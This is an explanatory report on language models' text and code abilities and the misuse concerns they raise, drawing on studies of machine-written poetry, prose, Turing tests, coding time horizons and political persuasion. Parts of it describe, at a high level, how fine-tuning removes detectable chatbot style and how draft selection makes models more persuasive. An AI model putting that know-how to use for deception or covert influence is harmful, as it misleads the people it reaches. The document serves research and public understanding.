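# Text and code capabilities of language models that raise misuse and monitoring concerns

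## What are these capabilities, and when did they first cause concern?

A language model is a program that produces text or computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write letters, school essays, poems, sales scripts and software. Some people also use them to deceive, steal or break into computers. Public concern dates from February 2019, when the company OpenAI held back its best model because it feared what others might write with it. People first worried about mass-produced fake news and spam, and have since come to worry about fraud, surveillance and hacking as well.

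### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a token averaged about 0.7 of a word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a" and the model gives these (invented) probabilities: "cup" 1/2, "mug" 1/4, "glass" 1/8, "bowl" 1/8. The program draws one at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At GPT-3's average, a 500-word page takes about 700 rounds.

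Whoever runs the model can adjust how it draws each token, a step engineers call sampling. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual controls. A lower "temperature" favours the more likely tokens, and near zero the output becomes predictable and repetitive. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k set to 2, the model in the tea example picks "cup" two times in three and "mug" otherwise. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, so the number of tokens kept varies from one point in the sentence to the next.

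Entropy measures how open the next choice is. For each candidate, multiply its probability p by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, then add up the results:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The tea sentence gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and a token that is certain would give 0. After "The capital of France is", the entropy is close to zero because nearly all the probability is on "Paris". Entropy is higher in the first line of a poem, where many choices are open, than at the closing bracket in a line of code, where there are almost none.

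Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower scores indicating better prediction. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually appeared, taking the nth root for a text of n tokens, and inverting the result. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Stock phrases score low and gibberish scores high. Researchers also use perplexity to compare models. GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back, scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports a score of about 1 to 2 for human readers.

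### Why one process yields essays, poems and programs

This procedure applies to poetry and code as well as prose. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and web pages contain reviews, interviews, sonnets and source code. A model needs some grasp of rhyme and line length to predict a sonnet well, and it has to keep track of brackets and names that appeared many lines earlier to predict a program well.

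The text a model is given then determines what kind of writing it produces. When the GPT-3 researchers gave the model the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. When they put three sample articles before the request, it reliably produced news. People found other uses for GPT-2 within months, including code completion, poetry, chatbots, games and grammar correction, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

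Developers now add a second stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that they reward a model for answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that can be verified as correct. Code is well suited to verification because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

A chatbot replies with text, and the person who asked for it decides what to do next. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. This matters for misuse because a person who uses a chatbot to write a harmful message still has to copy it, send it and deal with the answer, while an agent can do much of that itself.

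How people can access a model matters as much as what it can do. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and update its safeguards for everybody at once. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which lets researchers and small firms adapt the model to a neglected language or keep medical records off other people's servers. But malicious users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, the maker does not see how people use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

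The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, estimates that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a provider's safeguards prevent unmonitored use of any given ability for about that long.

### Misuse and uplift

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to deceive, steal, harass, surveil or attack. For example, a litigant misuses a chatbot by having it invent court cases to mislead a judge. If the chatbot invents a case by mistake, that is a malfunction. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, whereas misinformation is false content regardless of intent. Fraud is deception for money or some other gain.

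Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other tools available. It is hard to measure because it depends on the skills and tools the person already has. A model that writes fluent emails may greatly help a swindler who cannot write the victim's language but add little for one who already has proven templates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

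Policymakers reason similarly about a model's release when they assess its marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a weakness in this approach, which is that releases can each add an acceptably small risk but together add a large one.

### GPT-2 and the fear of deceptive text at scale

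OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but the company released only a much smaller version. It foresaw four malicious uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, but a program could do it more cheaply and produce as many variations as someone wanted.

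Even so, GPT-2's output was erratic. OpenAI said it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and some passages described fires burning under water.

The company called its decision an experiment and conceded that others could reproduce the model. Opinion was immediately divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published a day later on the machine-learning site fast.ai, made a case for release, which it said had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know the right answer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes both the debate and the continuing support for releasing models in stages.

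OpenAI released the model in stages. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. Between releases, it gave outside researchers access and watched online forums for signs of abuse.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article and asked readers whether the result was credible. Readers rated output from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions reached around 75%, statistically similar to real *Times* articles. But the researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, so these figures reflect what a person can produce with a model more than what a model can produce alone. In a follow-up without this selection, they asked readers for their reasons.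 Many who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on forums, but no clear sharing of malicious code. These people showed little technical understanding, and their interest, which press coverage seems to have stirred up, had declined by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public, as the researchers acknowledged. They also knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. Withholding the weights had limits too, since a group of students published a similar model before OpenAI released the full one, partly to show that it was feasible.

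### GPT-3 and the news-article test

The GPT-3 paper addressed the worry about fake news by measuring how well people could recognize machine-written articles. The researchers gave models of different sizes 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had them write matching articles of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 76% of the time for the smallest ordinary one. For the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was also 52% when the articles were about 500 words long.

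The result is more striking because these readers knew that some of the articles were fakes. But the experiment tested only whether they could tell if a person or a model wrote each article, not whether they would have believed the story, shared it or changed their minds. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) repeated the finding with 1,054 participants and six newer models, including open-weight ones with as few as 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size.

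The paper's section on misuse opened with the claim that language models could help with any harmful activity that depends on writing. Its examples were misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, in which someone invents a role or story to win a victim's trust. Many of these had needed people who could write well, and a model might remove that need.

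When *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* was published, OpenAI's monitoring of forums since GPT-2 had found few experiments with misuse and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups, partly because methods for controlling what a model wrote were still immature. The paper illustrates the obstacle with a disinformation bot that is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. Such a bot saves labour, but a person still has to read everything it produces, which limits how large the operation can grow. The researchers expected later models to become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users.

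### Counting reported cases

By 2024 there were enough real cases of misuse to classify. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew up categories from earlier literature, then tested and revised them against media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, found the reports through keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two researchers reviewed each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, the team had 191 cases.

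In nearly nine in ten cases, people used the systems' ordinary capabilities. The rest were attacks on the systems themselves, such as getting past safeguards or corrupting training data, and almost all of these were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues sort the misuses of ordinary capabilities into ten tactics. The table shows how often they linked each tactic with text and with any medium; a single case can count more than once.

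| Tactic | What the person does | Text | All media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts as a real person | 3 | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting | Runs invented online personas | 18 | 48 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies output | 24 | 44 |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, documents or events | 12 | 34 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material of an adult without consent | 1 | 24 |
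| Appropriated likeness | Alters or reuses a real person's features | 4 | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | 7 | 12 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material of children | 1 | 10 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors output to particular people | 5 | 7 |
| Counterfeit | Passes off an imitation as the original | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 78 | 258 |

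The study's main finding, that faking real or invented people is the most common kind of misuse, is largely about cloned voices, pictures and video. Text accounts for 78 of the 258 links (30%), and code does not appear as a medium. Text is most prominent in scaling and in running false personas, where volume matters.

The leading goals were swaying opinion (27%), making money from products or services (21%) and scams and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up 1.2%, based on three entries. Marchal and colleagues describe the larger figures as shares of cases, but the underlying counts add up to 249 uses of tactics, so a case that combined several tactics counts more than a case that used one.

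Press reports are also a poor way to measure misuse. Journalists favour sensational cases, covert operations stay hidden, and companies may not disclose attacks. Marchal and colleagues say their data probably miss some uses, such as disguising malicious code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported, the shares don't measure how common any kind of misuse is, only what had come to light by early 2024. Most of those cases were simple and required little technical skill.

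Anthropic's report of September 2026 draws on a different kind of evidence, the company's own investigations of how people used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm:

- cyber operations
- influence operations, meaning coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- development of conventional weapons
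- distillation, the training of one model on another's output, in these cases without permission

Influence operations and fraud were already prominent in the 2024 study. Surveillance and weapons work had no category of their own there, and cyber operations, which had only three entries, now come first in Anthropic's list. Part of the difference must come from what each observer could see. A provider can see someone building a tool to track dissidents long before a reporter could, though it sees only its own service. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so its list shows what people have attempted but not how often.

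The change in cyber operations seems harder to attribute to a difference in vantage point. In most of the operations Anthropic describes, agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The need for a human reader held back the 2020 disinformation bot, but people have far less to check in operations like these. The operations also did not need Anthropic's strongest models. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the more capable Fable and Mythos classes appeared in only one case in the report, which was a case of distillation.

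## How close to human work are the prose, verse, scripts and code?

Short poems and prose passages by language models now pass for human work with most readers, and many of those readers prefer them. Trained writers are more critical, but even they preferred a model's prose after researchers trained the model on the author it was imitating. People who run code usually care more about whether it works than whether it looks hand-written. On tests with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

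Researchers have asked whether people can tell that a machine wrote something, whether they prefer it to human work, and whether it achieves its purpose. The same text can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a reader may mistake a machine's sonnet for a person's but find it dull, and a fraudulent email can deceive its recipient without being admired as writing.

### Verse

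Much of the current debate goes back to Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write five more in each poet's style. They kept the first five it produced, without selecting for quality. Smithsonian magazine reported that 1,634 people took part, each reading ten poems, half by a single poet and half imitations of that poet. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was by the poet or by ChatGPT 46.6% of the time.

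That is worse than guessing, which over more than 16,000 judgements would almost certainly have scored within about a point of 50%. So the readers noticed some difference between the two sets of poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When they explained their choices, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems, apparently mistaking difficulty for a machine's incoherence. In a separate experiment, participants rated poems on 14 qualities and scored the machine's higher, including for rhythm and beauty.

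Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the result reflects the readers' taste and tells us little about the quality of the verse. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Davis found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in the machine's fifty poems. One "imitation" of Chaucer was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 were in four-line stanzas, most with the same two rhyme schemes. A crude rule would therefore have done much better than the readers. Davis calculates that about 88% of the poems are sorted correctly by labeling a poem machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB.

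Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, so its accuracy on them somewhat overstates how well it works. It also did well on other human verse, misjudging only 15% of the 702 poems in a published anthology, but a user could defeat it by asking for free verse. Still, the rule shows that the poems contained evidence of who or what wrote them, and that readers did not know what to look for. Davis expects that readers would have done very well after seeing a few labelled examples.

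Davis also points out that the chosen poets are mostly difficult, and that Tennyson, Kipling or Frost might have been better received. Unreliable taste is not new. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen unsigned poems, and some of them praised bombast and disliked a sonnet by John Donne. A 2024 post about the poetry study on the blog Marginal Revolution replied to this kind of objection that poor taste does not much reduce the importance of the result. The post is right about misuse, because a person passing off machine verse has to satisfy real readers, whatever their taste. But Davis has the better case on whether ChatGPT-3.5 was a good poet, which the preferences of people who rarely read poetry could not have settled. About 90% of the participants read poems a few times a year or less. Those with more experience did no better at spotting the imitations, but there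 were few of them.

Two later experiments used better-prepared readers and newer models. In one, *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026), the researchers put GPT-4 through a seven-month poetry workshop in Hebrew. In each session they explained a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the lesson for later use. The researchers never changed its weights. The model took the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher released a book of its poems after light editing.

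In the test, 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read three poems by the model and three by established poets, without knowing the proportions. They called the human poems human in 54% of cases and the machine poems human in 52%. That two-point gap could be due to chance. With only 150 judgements of each kind of poem, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +18 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the poems apart. Tohar and colleagues had also chosen the 18 machine poems from a larger batch, to remove near-duplicates and widen the range of subjects. Human selection therefore contributed to the result, as it did in the Cornell test of GPT-2, in addition to the months of coaching that two of the researchers gave the model.

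Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, wanted to test the kind of low-effort verse likely to flood the internet. They cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for one more stanza, and used whatever it returned, unedited. They then showed 126 native speakers a mix of machine stanzas and the real continuations, never both from the same poem. Participants identified the source correctly 45.8% of the time (confidence interval 43.3% to 48.3%). Their accuracy was 40.2% on modern free verse and 51.4%, close to chance, on nonsense poetry, a genre full of invented words.

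Here too, readers failed to use a helpful clue. The modern poems by humans mostly did not rhyme, but the model often added rhymes in its continuations. It turned one free-verse poem about a jellyfish museum, with anti-war undertones, into something like a conventional love lyric. Participants noticed the rhymes and rated them accordingly, but this did not help them identify the author. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy. Nor did a background in poetry, though the sample included few professionals.

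In a study by Marklová and colleagues, readers also liked the machine's stanzas more than the human ones, rating them 2.0 on average against 1.4 on a five-point scale. But they gave an average of 1.0 to stanzas they believed a machine had written and 2.3 to those they believed a person had written. The researchers conclude that belief about authorship is linked to enjoyment, but they leave open which affects the other. Readers may mark down what they take for machine work, or they may assume that a stanza they dislike was written by a machine.

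Skill at formal verse seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the language. The Hebrew workshop failed to teach GPT-4 consistent rhyme and metre, and the researchers suspected that a system that generates text one word at a time cannot plan ahead as rhyme requires. But GPT-4.5 generates text the same way, and the Czech readers rated the rhymes in its nonsense stanzas almost exactly as highly as those in the originals. Writing a single stanza with a pattern to copy is easier than writing a whole formal poem, but the Czech result is still evidence against a general barrier to rhyme.

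### Prose

The most careful comparison in fiction and literary non-fiction is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compared models with graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. Both were given the same assignment, to write an excerpt of up to 450 words on specified content in the style of a named author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers saw unlabelled pairs of one human and one machine excerpt, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing and 516 college-educated members of the public made 10,920 judgements in total.

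The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the instructions and some examples. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (continued its training) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

They report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each pair contains one human and one machine excerpt, so if readers choose the machine's with probability p, the odds for it are p/(1 − p) and the odds for its rival are the inverse. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

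OR = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means odds of about 2.86 to 1, or a 74% chance that a reader picks the machine's text. The table gives all the results as percentages. The figures for fine-tuned models are the researchers' own, and those for prompted models are approximate conversions from the researchers' odds ratios.

| Readers | Model | Chose the machine for style | Chose the machine for quality |
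|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, trained readers rated the human excerpt higher on quality nearly three times in four, while the public tended to prefer the machine's. After fine-tuning, trained readers also preferred the machine's excerpts, narrowly on quality and strongly on style.

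Some of the disagreement comes from general readers having little shared taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the public. The public's average preference of 57% is a real tendency, but these readers hardly agree with each other, so a publisher could not use it to predict much about any one reader.

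The trained readers seem to have been reacting to habits of style. Before the models were fine-tuned, readers were less likely to choose excerpts that detection software rated as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for part of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable difference. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. This figure excludes the labour of turning the raw text into a novel.

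This is limited evidence that machines now write better than experts. The human writers were imitating someone else on request, which most would probably not choose as a way to show their ability, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything its target author had published. The passages were also short. The researchers kept to 450 words partly because models at the time could not sustain a plot and a theme over many thousands. The clearest lesson for misuse is that the bland chatbot voice many people recognise comes from how developers train a model and how users prompt it, and that someone with a modest budget and enough samples of a person's writing can remove it.

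Most writing that matters for fraud or spam is plainer than literary prose. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* covers short messages meant to help people lose weight. In its second phase, readers took half of the model's messages for human ones and recognised 62.5% of the human messages as human. They found 82% of the model's messages at least somewhat helpful, against 88% of the human ones. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared titles for medical papers and preferred the model's in 61.8% of pairs. Neither experiment tested whether the messages led to weight loss or the titles attracted more readers. The results suggest that models could write acceptable everyday prose without the special training that literary prose needed.

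### Who can spot machine-written text?

With prose, as with verse, readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can tell machine writing from human writing. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews experiments with text, pictures and video and finds that people judging the output of newer systems often do no better than chance, even when they feel certain. Readers of news articles had the same difficulty in the GPT-3 experiment and in its repetition by Loth and colleagues.

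Mixed authorship makes the task even harder. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters read texts with five degrees of machine involvement, from none to full. They were right 19% of the time, though the 50% expected from a coin toss is not a fair baseline because they could also answer "mixture". Of 30 texts written entirely by a machine, raters called 17 a mixture and 10 purely human. They did about as badly with the 30 human texts, calling 12 a mixture and 13 machine-written. With 30 texts in a group these shares are rough, but there is no sign that the raters had a reliable method.

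Some people can reliably tell machine-written articles from human-written ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article. These users looked for stock vocabulary and for subtler signs such as formality and a lack of originality, and they stayed accurate when the researchers had paraphrased the machine's text to disguise it.

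This fits Davis's guess that the poetry readers lacked examples more than ability. The Czech and American readers' literary education taught them little about how a chatbot writes, which people learn quickly by using one every day. But most people who receive an email do not have five attentive judges to examine it. Detection that relies on a model's stylistic habits may also fail when a writer has trained the model to drop them, as in the fine-tuning experiment.

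### Scripts and conversation

A script has to work when spoken or followed, and often it has to adapt to the other person's replies. The nearest thing to a blind test of this is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, explains that Alan Turing adapted the test from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. His criterion was whether judges would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. The often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30% of judges for five minutes was his prediction about machines around the year 2000.

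Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-way Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, scored 56% with the same instruction, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23%. As with the poems, the judges had a consistent idea of what a person sounds like, and GPT-4.5 matched it more closely than real people did.

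That 73% depends on the model, the instruction and the set-up. *Who are you?* describes an earlier public game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner, either a person or a model playing a character, and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of games overall and 60% of games against a model, so the models passed as human 40% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 73%, because judges who see a person and a machine side by side must choose between them, while players with one partner can call everybody human.

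Both tests cover only brief typed chat with a single stranger. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) criticises the classic format for capturing only a narrow range of conversation, and its experiment mixes several people and several models. Group conversation may be harder to fake. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B wrote whole online discussions among several users, and participants mistook these for human ones in 39% of cases. Participants were most accurate on threads of eight posts and near chance at sixteen, possibly because they lost concentration. The overall effect of length was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that machine-written text is harder to detect in longer threads.

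People still recognize machines more often in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk aloud. Human judges correctly identified 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine and 70% of those between two people. Across all the recordings, they were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models used as judges averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several classified almost every recording as human.

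Even the human judges would struggle to use this skill on their own telephone calls. Suppose that one call in twenty comes from a machine and that a listener performs as the judges did. Out of 1,000 calls, the listener would flag 42 of the 50 from machines, but also about 285 of the 950 from people. Only around 13% of the flagged calls would be from machines. If a human caller reads out a model's script, the listener can judge only by the words.

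Impersonating a particular person is harder than passing as an unspecified human, and there is less evidence about it. According to *Who are you?*, most earlier research on this compared a model's survey answers or its decisions in economic games with those of the person it was copying. A close match on a questionnaire is weak evidence that the model could fool that person's friends. Scores for seeming human also don't show whether a script persuades the people who hear it, which researchers measure with a different kind of experiment.

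### Code

Whether code looks human-written matters in a few settings, such as a programming course where the teacher wants to know who did the homework. Elsewhere, people first judge code by whether it works, regardless of who or what wrote it. Developers can also use this test to train models, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly at programming. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers train models on checkable answers. It warns that models may not have improved at the same rate on other work.

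The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon: the time that people typically take over tasks which a model completes with a 50% success rate. To find it, METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A review on the blog emptysqua.re explains that people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, and that METR took a geometric mean of the successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, for a task that takes a person time t,

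P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls away. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself takes, and a long horizon does not guarantee reliable work. If b is set at 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 6 hours 45 minutes. The 80% figure would matter more to somebody who needs a program to work the first time.

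Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and the best models of March 2025 managed about an hour. Growth has also sped up. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

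ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's timings were off by as much as one skilled person differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour estimate anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly harder for models than tasks that take two minutes, so a tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth in some apparently rapid periods may therefore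 have been easier to achieve than in others.

A larger disagreement concerns work outside the test. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, while a programmer's day includes vague requests and colleagues who change their minds. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. That is double the share in March, but METR's figure for a similar success rate is 27 hours, roughly ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success, where estimates derived from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These comparisons mix different tasks and partly rely on conversions from another index, so the exact multiples deserve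 little weight, but the gap is too wide for these problems alone to explain.

In one open-ended METR task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

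The horizons are therefore good evidence about jobs with a clear test of success, such as much intrusion into computer systems, where an attacker soon learns whether the code has gained access. They are weaker evidence about other jobs, including most of the work of designing a large, maintainable product.

### Older models and forewarned readers

The code figures describe models released in 2026, but most of the poems, stories and conversations in the reader studies above came from ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are several generations older. Newer models can probably write at least as convincingly when asked. Readers may have improved too. More than a billion people now use these systems, and if frequent use teaches people to recognise the style, a public that scored 46.6% on ChatGPT-3.5's poems in 2024 might do better on the same poems today. Finding out whether models or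 readers have improved more would require a new experiment with current models and current readers.

Results also depend on whether a person selects or edits the output. Marklová and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which readers could not tell machine-made haiku from human ones and gave the highest beauty scores to machine haiku that a person had helped produce. A spammer who sends a million messages cannot select or edit each one, so unedited output is the right comparison for spam. A forger working on one important letter can use the best of many drafts, and most experiments that use a model's first attempt will understate what that person can do.

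Almost all of these studies also told people to look for machine-written text. Someone reading an ordinary email has no such warning and may never ask who wrote it, so the experiments probably overstate how often people notice machine text in daily life. But they also removed clues that people normally use, such as the sender's address, a shared history or the chance to ring back. A bank customer who doesn't recognise machine-written text can still notice that the bank has never written from that address before.

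## Does machine-written text change minds or spread falsehoods?

Language models can change people's minds in conversation, and they now persuade better than expert humans in typed exchanges. Most of the effect fades within months, and it depends on people having a long political discussion with a model, which they seldom start on their own. Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. Those that reached more used radio stations and state news outlets that already had an audience.

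### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues. They measured the effect as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

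Participants could leave after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

The researchers then looked for what raised the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
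|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing among drafts, in models the developers had already refined | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

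The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the later stages of training, so those stages mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale. The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft reply would shift the reader's views most, and used it to choose among drafts. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model and run it where no provider would see it.

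Tailoring, the method that has most worried critics of political advertising, added the least. The researchers tried three ways of giving the model information such as the participant's age, party and stated reasons, and none added more than a point.

The more persuasive conversations contained more claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasive effect, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the newer GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts and evidence (62%) than under other instructions (78%).

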